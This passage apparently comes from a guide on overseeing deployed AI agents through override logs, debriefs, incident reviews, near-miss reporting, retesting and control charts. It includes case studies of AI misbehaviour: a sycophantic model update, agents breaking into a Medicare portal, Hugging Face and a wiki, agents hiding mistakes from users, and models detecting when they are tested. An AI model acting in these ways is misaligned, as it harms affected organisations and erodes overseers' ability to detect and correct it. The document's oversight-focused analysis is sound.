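Eight of the shop's eleven overrides had the same reason. Herrmann wants managers to watch for such repetition and says it can be a sign that the company should reconfigure the system.

He doesn't say how often is too often. One way to decide is to compare the time spent on overrides with the time needed to fix the problem. At five minutes each, eight overrides a week take forty minutes. If it takes six hours to change the agent's matching rule and test the result, the change saves that much time in nine weeks. This leaves out the people who accepted a wrong refusal and never wrote back, because they took up none of the shop's time. They still lost their money, so the shop should probably act sooner than it would based on working time alone. A single override may be enough reason to make a change if the error could do serious harm.

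The group can spot recurring problems only if employees record their reasons for overriding the agent in a form that can be counted. In free text, the same problem may appear as "gift", "wrong name" and "present from aunt". A short list of reasons with an "other" option works better, and the list needs a new reason if "other" becomes one of the most common choices. The group should still reread a few of the cases before it changes the agent. A low number of overrides is weak evidence that the agent is working well, because it may also mean that reviewers are accepting everything.

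### What debriefs achieve in other fields

Herrmann's cases show how companies organise this work, but not how much it helps. Researchers have better measurements for debriefs, or after-action reviews, in which people go over a recent event to do better next time. Armed forces have used debriefs for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted them.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) counts a discussion as a debrief only if it meets four conditions. Participants must work out lessons for themselves instead of just receiving feedback. The purpose must be improvement, not appraisal or punishment. Participants must also discuss specific events and use more than one source of information. The shop's meeting could qualify, but a monthly chat about whether the agent is "any good" would not.

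Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies. On average, people and teams that held debriefs performed 0.67 standard deviations better than comparison groups. If performance follows a bell curve, this would lift an average team from the 50th to about the 75th percentile of teams without debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but their percentages all match such shifts in rank, so the figure doesn't mean that a team makes 25% fewer mistakes.

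Three samples had extremely large effects, of 2.8 to 4.7 standard deviations. Without them, the average falls to 0.54, with an estimated 80% of true effects between 0.35 and 0.73. Effects were also larger with subjective ratings (1.07) than with objective measures (0.58). Only six of the 46 samples came from real work instead of simulations, although their average of 0.56 was close to that of the rest. Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random. In its guide to debriefing, the Australian Catholic University rates the quality of this evidence as modest because the results vary widely and the studies differ in quality.

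*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an average effect of 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, the outcomes in the meta-analysis include attitudes and knowledge as well as task performance. The higher average therefore doesn't show that debriefs improve people's work more than the earlier analysis suggested.

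The two analyses agree less about what makes a good debrief:

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur, as QIC-WD summarises them |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams do better when they lead their own review; individuals do better with an expert |
| Video or other records | Little difference (0.66 with aids, 0.62 without) | Objective records help |
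| A fixed structure | Larger effects with more structure, but only one sample had none | The degree of structure doesn't matter |
| Length | No clear relation; the average was 18 minutes | More than 20 minutes helps individuals more than teams |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that team debriefs had the largest average effect (1.20) when they aimed to improve the team and researchers measured the team's performance. When researchers measured individual members' performance instead, the average was 0.41. But the first group includes two of the three extreme results, and without them its average is 0.55. The remaining difference is too small to justify redesigning a meeting.

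On this evidence, the shop doesn't need an outside facilitator, and half an hour is long enough for a review meeting. The case for objective records is stronger for agents than for most human work, because a trace shows what the agent did without anyone having to remember it.

### What audit and feedback achieves

In healthcare, audit and feedback means measuring how well professionals follow a recommended practice and showing them the results. Cochrane's 2025 review *Audit and feedback*, by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, covers 292 randomised trials found in searches up to June 2020. Most of the trials involved doctors, and many dealt with prescribing or ordering tests.

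The review compared feedback with no feedback using 558 outcomes from 177 trials. When the trials were weighted by size, professionals who received feedback followed the recommended practice 6.2 percentage points more often on average (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). For example, doctors who prescribed correctly for 60 patients in 100 without feedback would do so for about 66 with it. The median improvement was only 2.7 points. The middle half of the outcomes ranged from 0 to 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no improvement.

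Feedback achieved more when performance had been poor to begin with and when the trial combined it with other measures, such as training. Effects were also larger when feedback

- gave people data on their own work instead of their team's
- compared them with the best performers or a benchmark
- came with the support of a respected colleague whom they already knew
- used interactive methods, not just a written report or a lecture
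- helped them to engage with the results and included an action plan.

Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another. The trials with action plans may have differed in other ways too, so the findings are reasonable guesses about what works. Some trials tested versions of feedback directly against each other, and they support feedback that compares recipients with their peers and is designed to help them find and act on the most important problems.

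Trials that gave feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than those that didn't, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Researchers may have repeated feedback where habits were hardest to change, so this doesn't prove that repetition does harm. But the shop can't assume that meeting weekly will achieve more than meeting every second week. It has other reasons to meet weekly at first, because a fault costs money every week it lasts and somebody has to check the last change. If several meetings in a row produce no decisions, the group could meet every second week and keep reading cases in between.

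### When the performance under discussion is a machine's

A doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics can prescribe fewer the next day, but the AI agent discussed at the shop's meeting isn't there to learn from it. Keiser's *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* covers 91 studies, in which technology mostly appears as an aid, for instance in performing the task, rather than as the thing the meeting is meant to improve.

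So the effect sizes in the studies can't predict how many wrong refunds a review meeting will prevent. The benefit could be smaller, because a team might learn a great deal about the agent but never change it, and the agent would then make as many errors as before. It could also be larger, because a doctor has to remember her new habit with every patient, while the block in the payment tool applies to all refunds once the technician switches it on.

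The research applies more directly to the reviewers' own work. Novak and Simmons can learn from feedback whether they open the traces, notice planted errors and interpret the policy the same way. Cochrane's findings suggest giving each of them her own results. But if they split forty planted errors evenly over eight weeks, each sees only twenty. A reviewer who catches twelve of those has caught 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. The shop can use these results to discuss which errors she missed, but not to decide which reviewer is better.

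It shouldn't use the figures for appraisals in any case. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli point out that people who expect punishment become defensive and share less information. This can also happen when the review is of an AI agent, though it is easy to forget. Brandt wrote the agent's instructions, the technician built the payment tool, and Simmons may have ticked a similar case a week earlier, so any of them might prefer to call a fault a one-off.

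A deployer can also measure for itself whether its meetings work. If the shop used the same agent in two countries, it could start the meetings in one country three months before the other and compare the results. Checking thirty random cases a week from each country for twelve weeks would probably reveal a difference if the meetings cut faults of method from 10% to 5%. The sample would most likely be too small to detect a fall in wrong refunds from 3% to 1.5%.

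## Reviewing incidents and near misses

The refund shop's Tuesday group still didn't know what would happen to the blocked refunds if the warehouse log failed again. Suppose it fails on a Saturday three weeks later. The block holds back 120 refunds, but the agent keeps repeating its requests, and the tool stores every one. When the log comes back in the evening, the tool pays them all, so 120 customers receive 310 payments. At €60 each, the 190 extra payments cost the shop €11,400.

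The shop needs an incident review, which examines one event closely and starts at once. If the shop waits until Tuesday, customers will have spent the money, and the payment tool may have overwritten its queue.

### Deciding in advance what gets a review

The engineers who keep Google's services running write a "postmortem" after a serious failure, a record of what happened, why, and what they will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers for one and advises teams to define their criteria before an incident occurs. Otherwise, the people whose work the review would examine may end up deciding whether to hold it. The shop could adapt the triggers like this:

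| Google's trigger | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| Downtime or degradation that users notice, beyond a threshold | One cause leads to more than €1,000 in wrong payments or refusals |
| Any loss of data | Someone receives another customer's data |
| An engineer on call has to step in | Anyone stops the agent or holds refunds |
| The repair takes too long | A fault lasts more than two weeks |
| Monitoring failed, so a person found the problem | A customer or a stocktake reveals a fault before the shop's own checks do |

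Any stakeholder at Google can also request a review. This matters at the shop because a helpline worker may notice a problem without knowing how much damage it did.

Reviews take time, so Google chooses deliberately when to write one. If the shop held a full review for each wrong refund of €40, it would have little time for other work. The last row of the table is useful because it can apply even when a fault costs little. If a fault cost €80 but only a customer noticed it, the shop's checks have a gap, and the next fault they miss may cost more.

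### From the hold to the last check

On Sunday morning, a customer tells the helpline that she has received €64 three times. Nobody understands the fault yet, but containment comes first, so Moreau, the owner's deputy, pauses all refunds and tells finance and the helpline.

Before the technician repairs anything, he copies the traces, the payment queue, the agent's instructions, the model version and the tool's settings. Restarting the tool first might clear the queue, which holds the evidence that the agent repeated its requests. He also suspends the automatic deletion of old traces. The reviewers can then build a timeline with each entry supported by a record.

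| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | Technician tests the new block with one refund, which it stops | List of changes |
| Saturday 13:05 | Log fails; agent starts repeating its requests | Traces |
| Saturday 21:40 | Log returns; tool pays 310 requests in four minutes | Payment records |
| Sunday 09:10 | Customer reports three payments | Call note |
| Sunday 09:55 | Moreau holds refunds | Record of holds |
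| Sunday 10:30 | Technician finishes copying the evidence | List of files |

The shop heard of the fault after eleven and a half hours, then took 45 minutes to respond. But the payments went out within four minutes, so a faster helpline would have saved little. The shop should look for something that would have prevented or limited the payments.

For each possible cause, the reviewers ask whether the harm would have been smaller or absent without it. They find five:

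- The agent's instructions tell it to try again after an error.
- The payment tool doesn't recognise a second request for the same order.
- The technician tested one refund while the log was working.
- The Tuesday group knew that nobody had tested an outage, but set no date for a test.
- The tool has no limit on how much it can pay in an hour.

None of these alone would have caused the loss. Each corrective action gets an owner and a deadline, as on Tuesdays, but someone who neither built the tool nor wrote the instructions should lead the review. The shop then tells the customers what happened and sends the findings to the agent's supplier, whose other clients may have the same problem.

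The last step is to check that the repairs exist and work. Simmons switches off the log in a test copy of the system, lets the agent repeat a request five times, and confirms that the tool pays only once. She does this a week after the deadline and again after three months, in case someone has removed the repair.

### Blameless review and accountability

Only the technician knows that he tested just one refund. If admitting it costs him his bonus, he will probably report that he "tested the block", and the review will miss one of the five causes.

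Google uses blameless reviews, which identify the contributing causes of an incident without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour. The engineers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If a technician ran only one test, for example, they would ask why one test seemed enough rather than conclude that he was careless. They might find that he had until Friday and no way to simulate an outage. Google reports that, in its experience, truly blameless reviews make systems more reliable, but it doesn't provide a comparison with teams that assign blame.

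One objection to blaming every failure on "the system" is that nobody then has to answer for it. The technician can point to the deadline, Brandt to the tool and the managing director to the supplier. Customers who lost money may reasonably want more than a list of contributing causes.

Defenders of blameless review reply that people can be accountable without being punished. The technician has to give a full account of what he did, and Brandt has to answer for finishing the repairs on time. Safety researchers such as James Reason also distinguish honest mistakes from recklessness and sabotage, which they would handle in a separate disciplinary procedure. Reason recommends a substitution test, in which reviewers ask whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in the same situation.

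The reviewer who ticked forty-four unopened traces in November is hard to judge by this test. Many people in her position would have skipped traces, but she also recorded something she knew was untrue. If she still ticks unopened traces now that she has a stand-in and may record them as unread, her manager should deal with it.

This reply is convincing only if the review also covers managers' decisions. Managers usually decide what counts as reckless, and they seldom apply that standard to their own deadlines. If a review examines the technician's test but not the Friday deadline, it protects the managers more than the technician.

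### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Software companies have long published reviews of outages, but reviews of a model's behaviour are newer. An early example is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

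OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, some of the expert testers who try out each new model had warned that its behaviour seemed slightly off. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but they had not told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The model did well on the general tests, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against these results, and it decided to release the model.

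The trial was especially unlikely to reveal this fault because it relied on ratings and preferences, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on both. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this helped to weaken the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

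OpenAI also found that several changes had each looked beneficial when it tested them separately but may have caused the problem together. The refund shop could make the same mistake if it tested its new instruction and new payment block separately but not together.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in a model's personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. Willison (2025), a programmer who had criticised OpenAI's first statement for lacking detail, compared the longer one to a good outage postmortem.

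OpenAI's review is blameless in Google's sense, since it names no employee, but in it OpenAI calls the decision to release the model wrong. A review can therefore hold an organisation to account without exposing any individual. However, OpenAI wrote this review itself, and promised changes in it without showing that they were made.

### Anthropic's six faults

The other widely read review from 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains how faults in the servers and software that run the company's model Claude led to worse answers for some users that August and September. In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar review, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three faults in its programming agent.

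| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler bug could discard the most likely next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 |
| A new default setting made the agent think less | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
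| The agent kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to be brief made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

User complaints, which began in early August 2025, were the first sign of a problem. Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August, when they had become more frequent. Complaints jumped on 29 August after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers, but nobody connected the two at first.

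The company's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If the model solved 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones, its overall success rate would fall by 0.2 × 0.8%, or 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d from a success rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² tasks before the change and as many after it. For this drop, that is a million tasks each time. In the worst hour of 31 August, when the fault affected 16% of requests, 2,500 each time would have been enough.

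This fault was more visible to individual users than it was in the averages. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send her follow-up requests there too, so one user could have problems all afternoon while the average hardly changed. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting Anthropic engineers' access to the faulty conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. The company responded by building more sensitive tests, planning to run tests continuously on the servers that customers use, and developing tools to investigate complaints without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate calculation behind the third fault with an exact one, which slightly reduced efficiency.

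In 2026, users again noticed the faults first. Nolan (2026) reported their complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nine days before the company published its findings. Anthropic had begun to investigate in early March, but again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the second fault, which had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The third fault went undetected through weeks of internal testing, until one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop in performance.

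Anthropic then promised to have more of its staff use the public build and to test every change to the agent's standing instructions on each model. It would gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. Anthropic also gave the faulty code to two of its models. When given all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

Anthropic appears to have learned something from the first review. The 2025 faults were in the servers, while those of 2026 were in the product built on top of them, and the company ruled out the servers immediately. But both reviews identify the lack of a quick way to tell whether a rise in complaints meant a new fault as a contributing cause. A check that only confirms each promised repair is in place could miss this, so the checker should also read the previous reviews and look for recurring causes.

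### Amazon and the search for one cause

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes that interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, a user error that it said could have occurred with any tool. It said the interruption was brief, affected one cost-management service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer enquiries. The company still reviewed the event under its "Correction of Error" process, which covers incidents whatever their effect on customers, and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

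In March, the dispute turned to Amazon's retail website, which had four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports what the Financial Times and CNBC found in internal documents. A document for the review meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted this before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website.

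Amazon published its own account on 11 March. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, from Last Week in AWS, counts this as Amazon's second correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. Amazon says that the meeting was a routine weekly one, the incidents were unrelated, and none involved AI-written code. In one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had allowed a user error to spread too far. It has since updated its internal guidance.

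The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers need two reviews before they release a change. Both accounts could be true if the rule covers all changes, whether or not AI helped to write them.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking for a single cause. By Amazon's account, the wiki was out of date, the tool gave bad advice, the engineer followed it, and the system let the damage spread. If any of these had been different, the harm would probably have been smaller. So the AI tool was one contributing cause, even though it wrote no code. Calling the event either "user error" or an AI failure leaves reviewers with fewer things to fix. If the newspaper's account is right, the deleted line is a reason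 to keep early drafts of a review along with the traces.

### Weak corrective actions

Hospitals have used a similar method, root cause analysis, for many years. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) criticises how it works in healthcare. The name encourages investigators to look for one root cause. Investigators also tend to examine each incident alone, and hospitals often fail to follow up on their recommendations. Many of those recommendations are weak, such as retraining staff or writing another policy.

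The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a ranking for its hospitals that orders actions taken after incidents from weak to strong. Training, warnings, new policies and double checks rank lowest because they depend on people remembering and paying attention every time. Checklists and lower workloads rank higher, and changes that make the error impossible or the task simpler rank highest. The ranking is based more on engineering judgement than on experiments, but it is easy to apply.

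Anthropic's exact calculation belongs near the top, because it removed the approximation that had gone wrong. Amazon's updated guidance and mandatory peer review belong near the bottom. Peer review is a double check, and it is weaker still if reviewers are short of time, as at the software company where they approved more and more changes without comment. OpenAI's promise to block releases over a model's behaviour lies somewhere between, because a failed test can stop a release automatically, but someone has to act on a tester's vague impression.

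At the shop, telling the technician to test more carefully would be the weakest response to the double payments. The strongest is to have the payment tool block a second payment for the same order number and item, so that customers who return two items from one order separately still get both payments. Training makes sense when someone didn't know what to do, but it shouldn't be the only action.

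### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

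| Stage | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the incident internally | 18 June | by 12 August | up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August | 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Agency staff notice the email | 10 September | 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 10 September | 15 September | 5 days |
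| The prime minister's office hears of it | 10 September | about 19 September | 9 days |

(The incident fell on 19 June in Australian time.)

Each delay had a different cause. For the first eight weeks, OpenAI didn't know about the access. It found it only in a review of its agents' past runs, which it had started after agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. That review was possible because OpenAI had kept the records. If it had deleted them after thirty days, as the refund shop might, it could have missed the incident, and Services Australia might have too. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the agency might not have discovered the access without the company's email.

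The second delay was deliberate. Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Some caution is reasonable, since a false report would waste the recipient's time. But during those four weeks, anyone else who found the portal's weakness could have exploited it, and only Services Australia could fix it. Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even when its information is incomplete.

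The email then went to an address where the public can send security tips, which staff check once a day. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as explaining that people had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. A notification procedure should therefore include a named contact, a second one if the first doesn't answer, and a rule that the sender keeps trying until a person confirms receipt. Services Australia also took several days, including a weekend, to handle the email.

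### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI had also lacked a rule for incidents that fell short of a security breach. Early in September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that company officials had known but decided not to disclose the episode, because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour that OpenAI had already reported. The company then conceded that it should be more open about such events, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

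On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a procedure for reporting behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains how it works. Any employee can flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. The third track, for complex cases, has no fixed timetable.

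Cases in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party fall under this third track, so the framework sets no deadline for publishing a case like Medicare. Kwon separately promised to notify affected parties immediately. That covers the more urgent need, but the promise is only a statement at a hearing, and OpenAI can change its practice.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, on cases such as models hiding mistakes from users or uploading files without permission. It warned that the reports don't show how often such cases happen. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI knows of no industry-wide standard for such disclosures and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

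The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also gone back over old records, as far as November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI's own models do much of the reading, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company has informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. He credited this monitoring for a later case in which the company alerted the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it is only one case, and one that the alarm caught. To learn how many incidents the alarm misses, OpenAI would have to plant test incidents or examine a random sample of runs that did not trigger it.

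Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites, and found none. People can't read that many transcripts, so the result depends on how well automatic screening detects breaches. The search is still much better evidence than an absence of complaints, since Services Australia hadn't noticed anything either.

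### Near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a ridge on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can write to its Aviation Safety Reporting System in confidence. NASA's analysts may ring the reporter to clarify something, then remove the identifying details, add the report to a public database and alert others to urgent hazards. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if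 the person reported it within ten days. This doesn't apply to accidents or crimes.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, and a rise may only mean that more people trust the system. The reports are useful mainly because they explain how something nearly went wrong.

OpenAI lets any employee flag a case, which is a step in this direction, but the reports go to the company's own teams, and other developers learn of them only if OpenAI publishes them. The AI industry has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation, where people can report to NASA instead of to those who can punish them.

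To learn about its own near misses, the shop needs little more than a short form and a reader who doesn't appraise the staff. If an employee stops the agent from sending one customer's order history to another, she records what nearly happened and how she noticed. The shop can also collect near misses without relying on staff to report them, by saving the trace for the Tuesday group each time the payment tool refuses a request from the agent. Had anyone been checking those traces on the Saturday of the outage, they would have seen the agent repeating its requests eight hours before the first double payment.

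Reporting of serious incidents should be mandatory, because the people at risk can't depend on a company's willingness to report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment.

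The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first, which is the lesson Kwon drew from the Medicare case. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

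Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until then or later. It doesn't require anyone to report a near miss, and it wouldn't apply to the double refunds, since the shop's agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

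## Retesting systems that are already in use

Simmons tested the repaired payment tool because the shop knew it had changed. Suppose in October the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model and announces the change in a newsletter that nobody at the shop reads. The instructions, tools and refund policy are the same, but the shop approved the agent when it ran on a different model.

Approval at launch covers one combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions, users and task, and it no longer applies once any of these changes enough. It also proves less than people tend to assume. Rao and colleagues point out that tests before launch mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

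An agent can also get worse even if nobody changes it. If members of a bargain-hunters' forum report that the shop refunds anyone who writes "I posted it on Monday", more people will write it when it isn't true. The agent will treat each message as before, but more of its refunds will be wrong.

### Which changes call for a retest

A useful definition comes from the US government's rules for its own agencies, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Applied to the refund agent, this might give the following rules:

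| Change | What the shop tests, and when |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The whole test set, before the switch |
| New instructions | The whole test set, before the switch |
| New tool or permission, such as issuing vouchers | The whole test set and new cases for the tool, including attempts to misuse it |
| New users or a new task, such as returns from France | New cases first, because the old ones don't cover the change |
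| An incident, or an alarm from the weekly figures | Cases like the ones that went wrong, at once |
| More refunds of the same kind, new prices, new helpline staff | Nothing until the scheduled test |

Small changes of wording need testing too, since one of Anthropic's faults in 2026 was an instruction to be brief that made its agent's code worse. Once the shop has a test set, running it takes little effort, so the shop can run it for every change to the instructions.

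The first row depends on the supplier. The contract should require the supplier to announce model changes in advance and to keep the old version available for a few weeks, so that the shop can compare the two versions and switch back if necessary.

The scheduled test is meant to catch changes that happen too gradually to have a date, such as the forum's effect on customers. Nobody has established how often to run it. A shop that loses money every week a fault lasts might test monthly, while a team whose agent sorts internal mail could test twice a year.

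### A test with a limit set in advance

The shop draws 300 cases from its records, 200 at random and 100 from past incidents, overrides and disagreements between reviewers. It removes the customers' personal details. Two reviewers agree on the right decision for each case and on the steps the agent must take. The agent then works through the cases in a test copy of the system, where it can't pay anyone.

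Both versions of the agent should handle the same 300 cases. Suppose the old version gets 12 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, with six cases that both get wrong. The new version has then fixed six old errors and made 14 new ones. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as bad for the new version as 14 to 6 would occur about 6% of the time. Since the agent's answers vary between runs, the shop should also repeat the test a few times before giving much weight to any single case.

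People can call this result chance or a decline depending on whether they want the new model, so the group has to set its limits before it sees the figures. It might allow no missing warehouse checks, no repeat of a past incident, and at most five more errors than the old version, in which case a new version with eight more fails. A limit like this will sometimes rule out a version that is no worse, but the shop loses little by keeping the old one for another month.

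The result leads to one of three decisions:

- **Keep.** The new version is within all the limits and goes into use.
- **Restrict.** If the extra errors all concern gift returns, the agent can handle everything else while employees take the gifts.
- **Withdraw.** If it skips the warehouse check, the shop returns to the old version or processes refunds by hand.

The group can make the third decision only if the shop has prepared for it. If the supplier has retired the old model and nobody has time to pay refunds by hand, the group will be inclined to find the new version acceptable.

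### How test sets go stale

A test set loses value when the rules change. After Brandt decided that the agent should pass incomplete returns to an employee, any test case that listed a payment for a single shoe as the correct answer was wrong. A test set also loses value when the work changes. For example, a set drawn in June contains few gift returns and none from customers who have read the forum.

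The test set also loses value through use. If the technician adjusts the instructions until the agent gets all 300 cases right, the agent may have improved only on those 300. He should make his adjustments using one part of the set and leave the rest for a colleague to run. If the supplier obtains the cases and trains a later model on them, the score can likewise rise without the agent improving on other cases.

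The shop could replace 30 cases every three months with recent ones, including some drawn at random. Each time, it should run the current agent on both the old set and the new one. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a lower score next time comes from a worse agent or harder cases.

An organisation can also check the test set against its weekly random sample. If the agent gets 1% of the random cases in the test set wrong but 4% of the random cases from last month, the set no longer represents the work.

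### Seeing a slow rise in the weekly figures

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits that it should rarely cross while nothing has changed. Walter Shewhart introduced the method for factories in the 1920s. Suppose a larger deployer reviews 400 random cases a week, about 33 hours of work at five minutes each, and its agent's error rate has long been 2%. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is

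√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, which is 2% + 3 × 0.7% = 4.1%. Since 4.1% of 400 is 16.4, the alarm goes off at 17 errors. If the true error rate is 2%, that happens about once in 300 weeks.

If the rate rises to 3% and stays there, the reviewers will find an average of 12 errors a week. They will find 17 or more, enough to trigger an alarm, in only 9.8% of weeks. The average wait for an alarm is therefore about ten weeks, and 13% of the time there will still have been no alarm after twenty. If the agent handles 10,000 cases a week, it will make about 1,000 extra errors in ten weeks.

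Pooling four weeks of reviews gives the deployer 1,600 cases, which halves the standard deviation and lowers the usual limit to 3.05%, or 49 errors. This alone does little to shorten the wait for an alarm. An error rate of 3% crosses the limit in only 46% of the four-week totals, and the deployer checks only once every four weeks, so the average wait is still about nine weeks. But false alarms now occur only about once in 28 years, so the deployer can lower the limit to 46 errors, which shortens the wait to between six and seven weeks.

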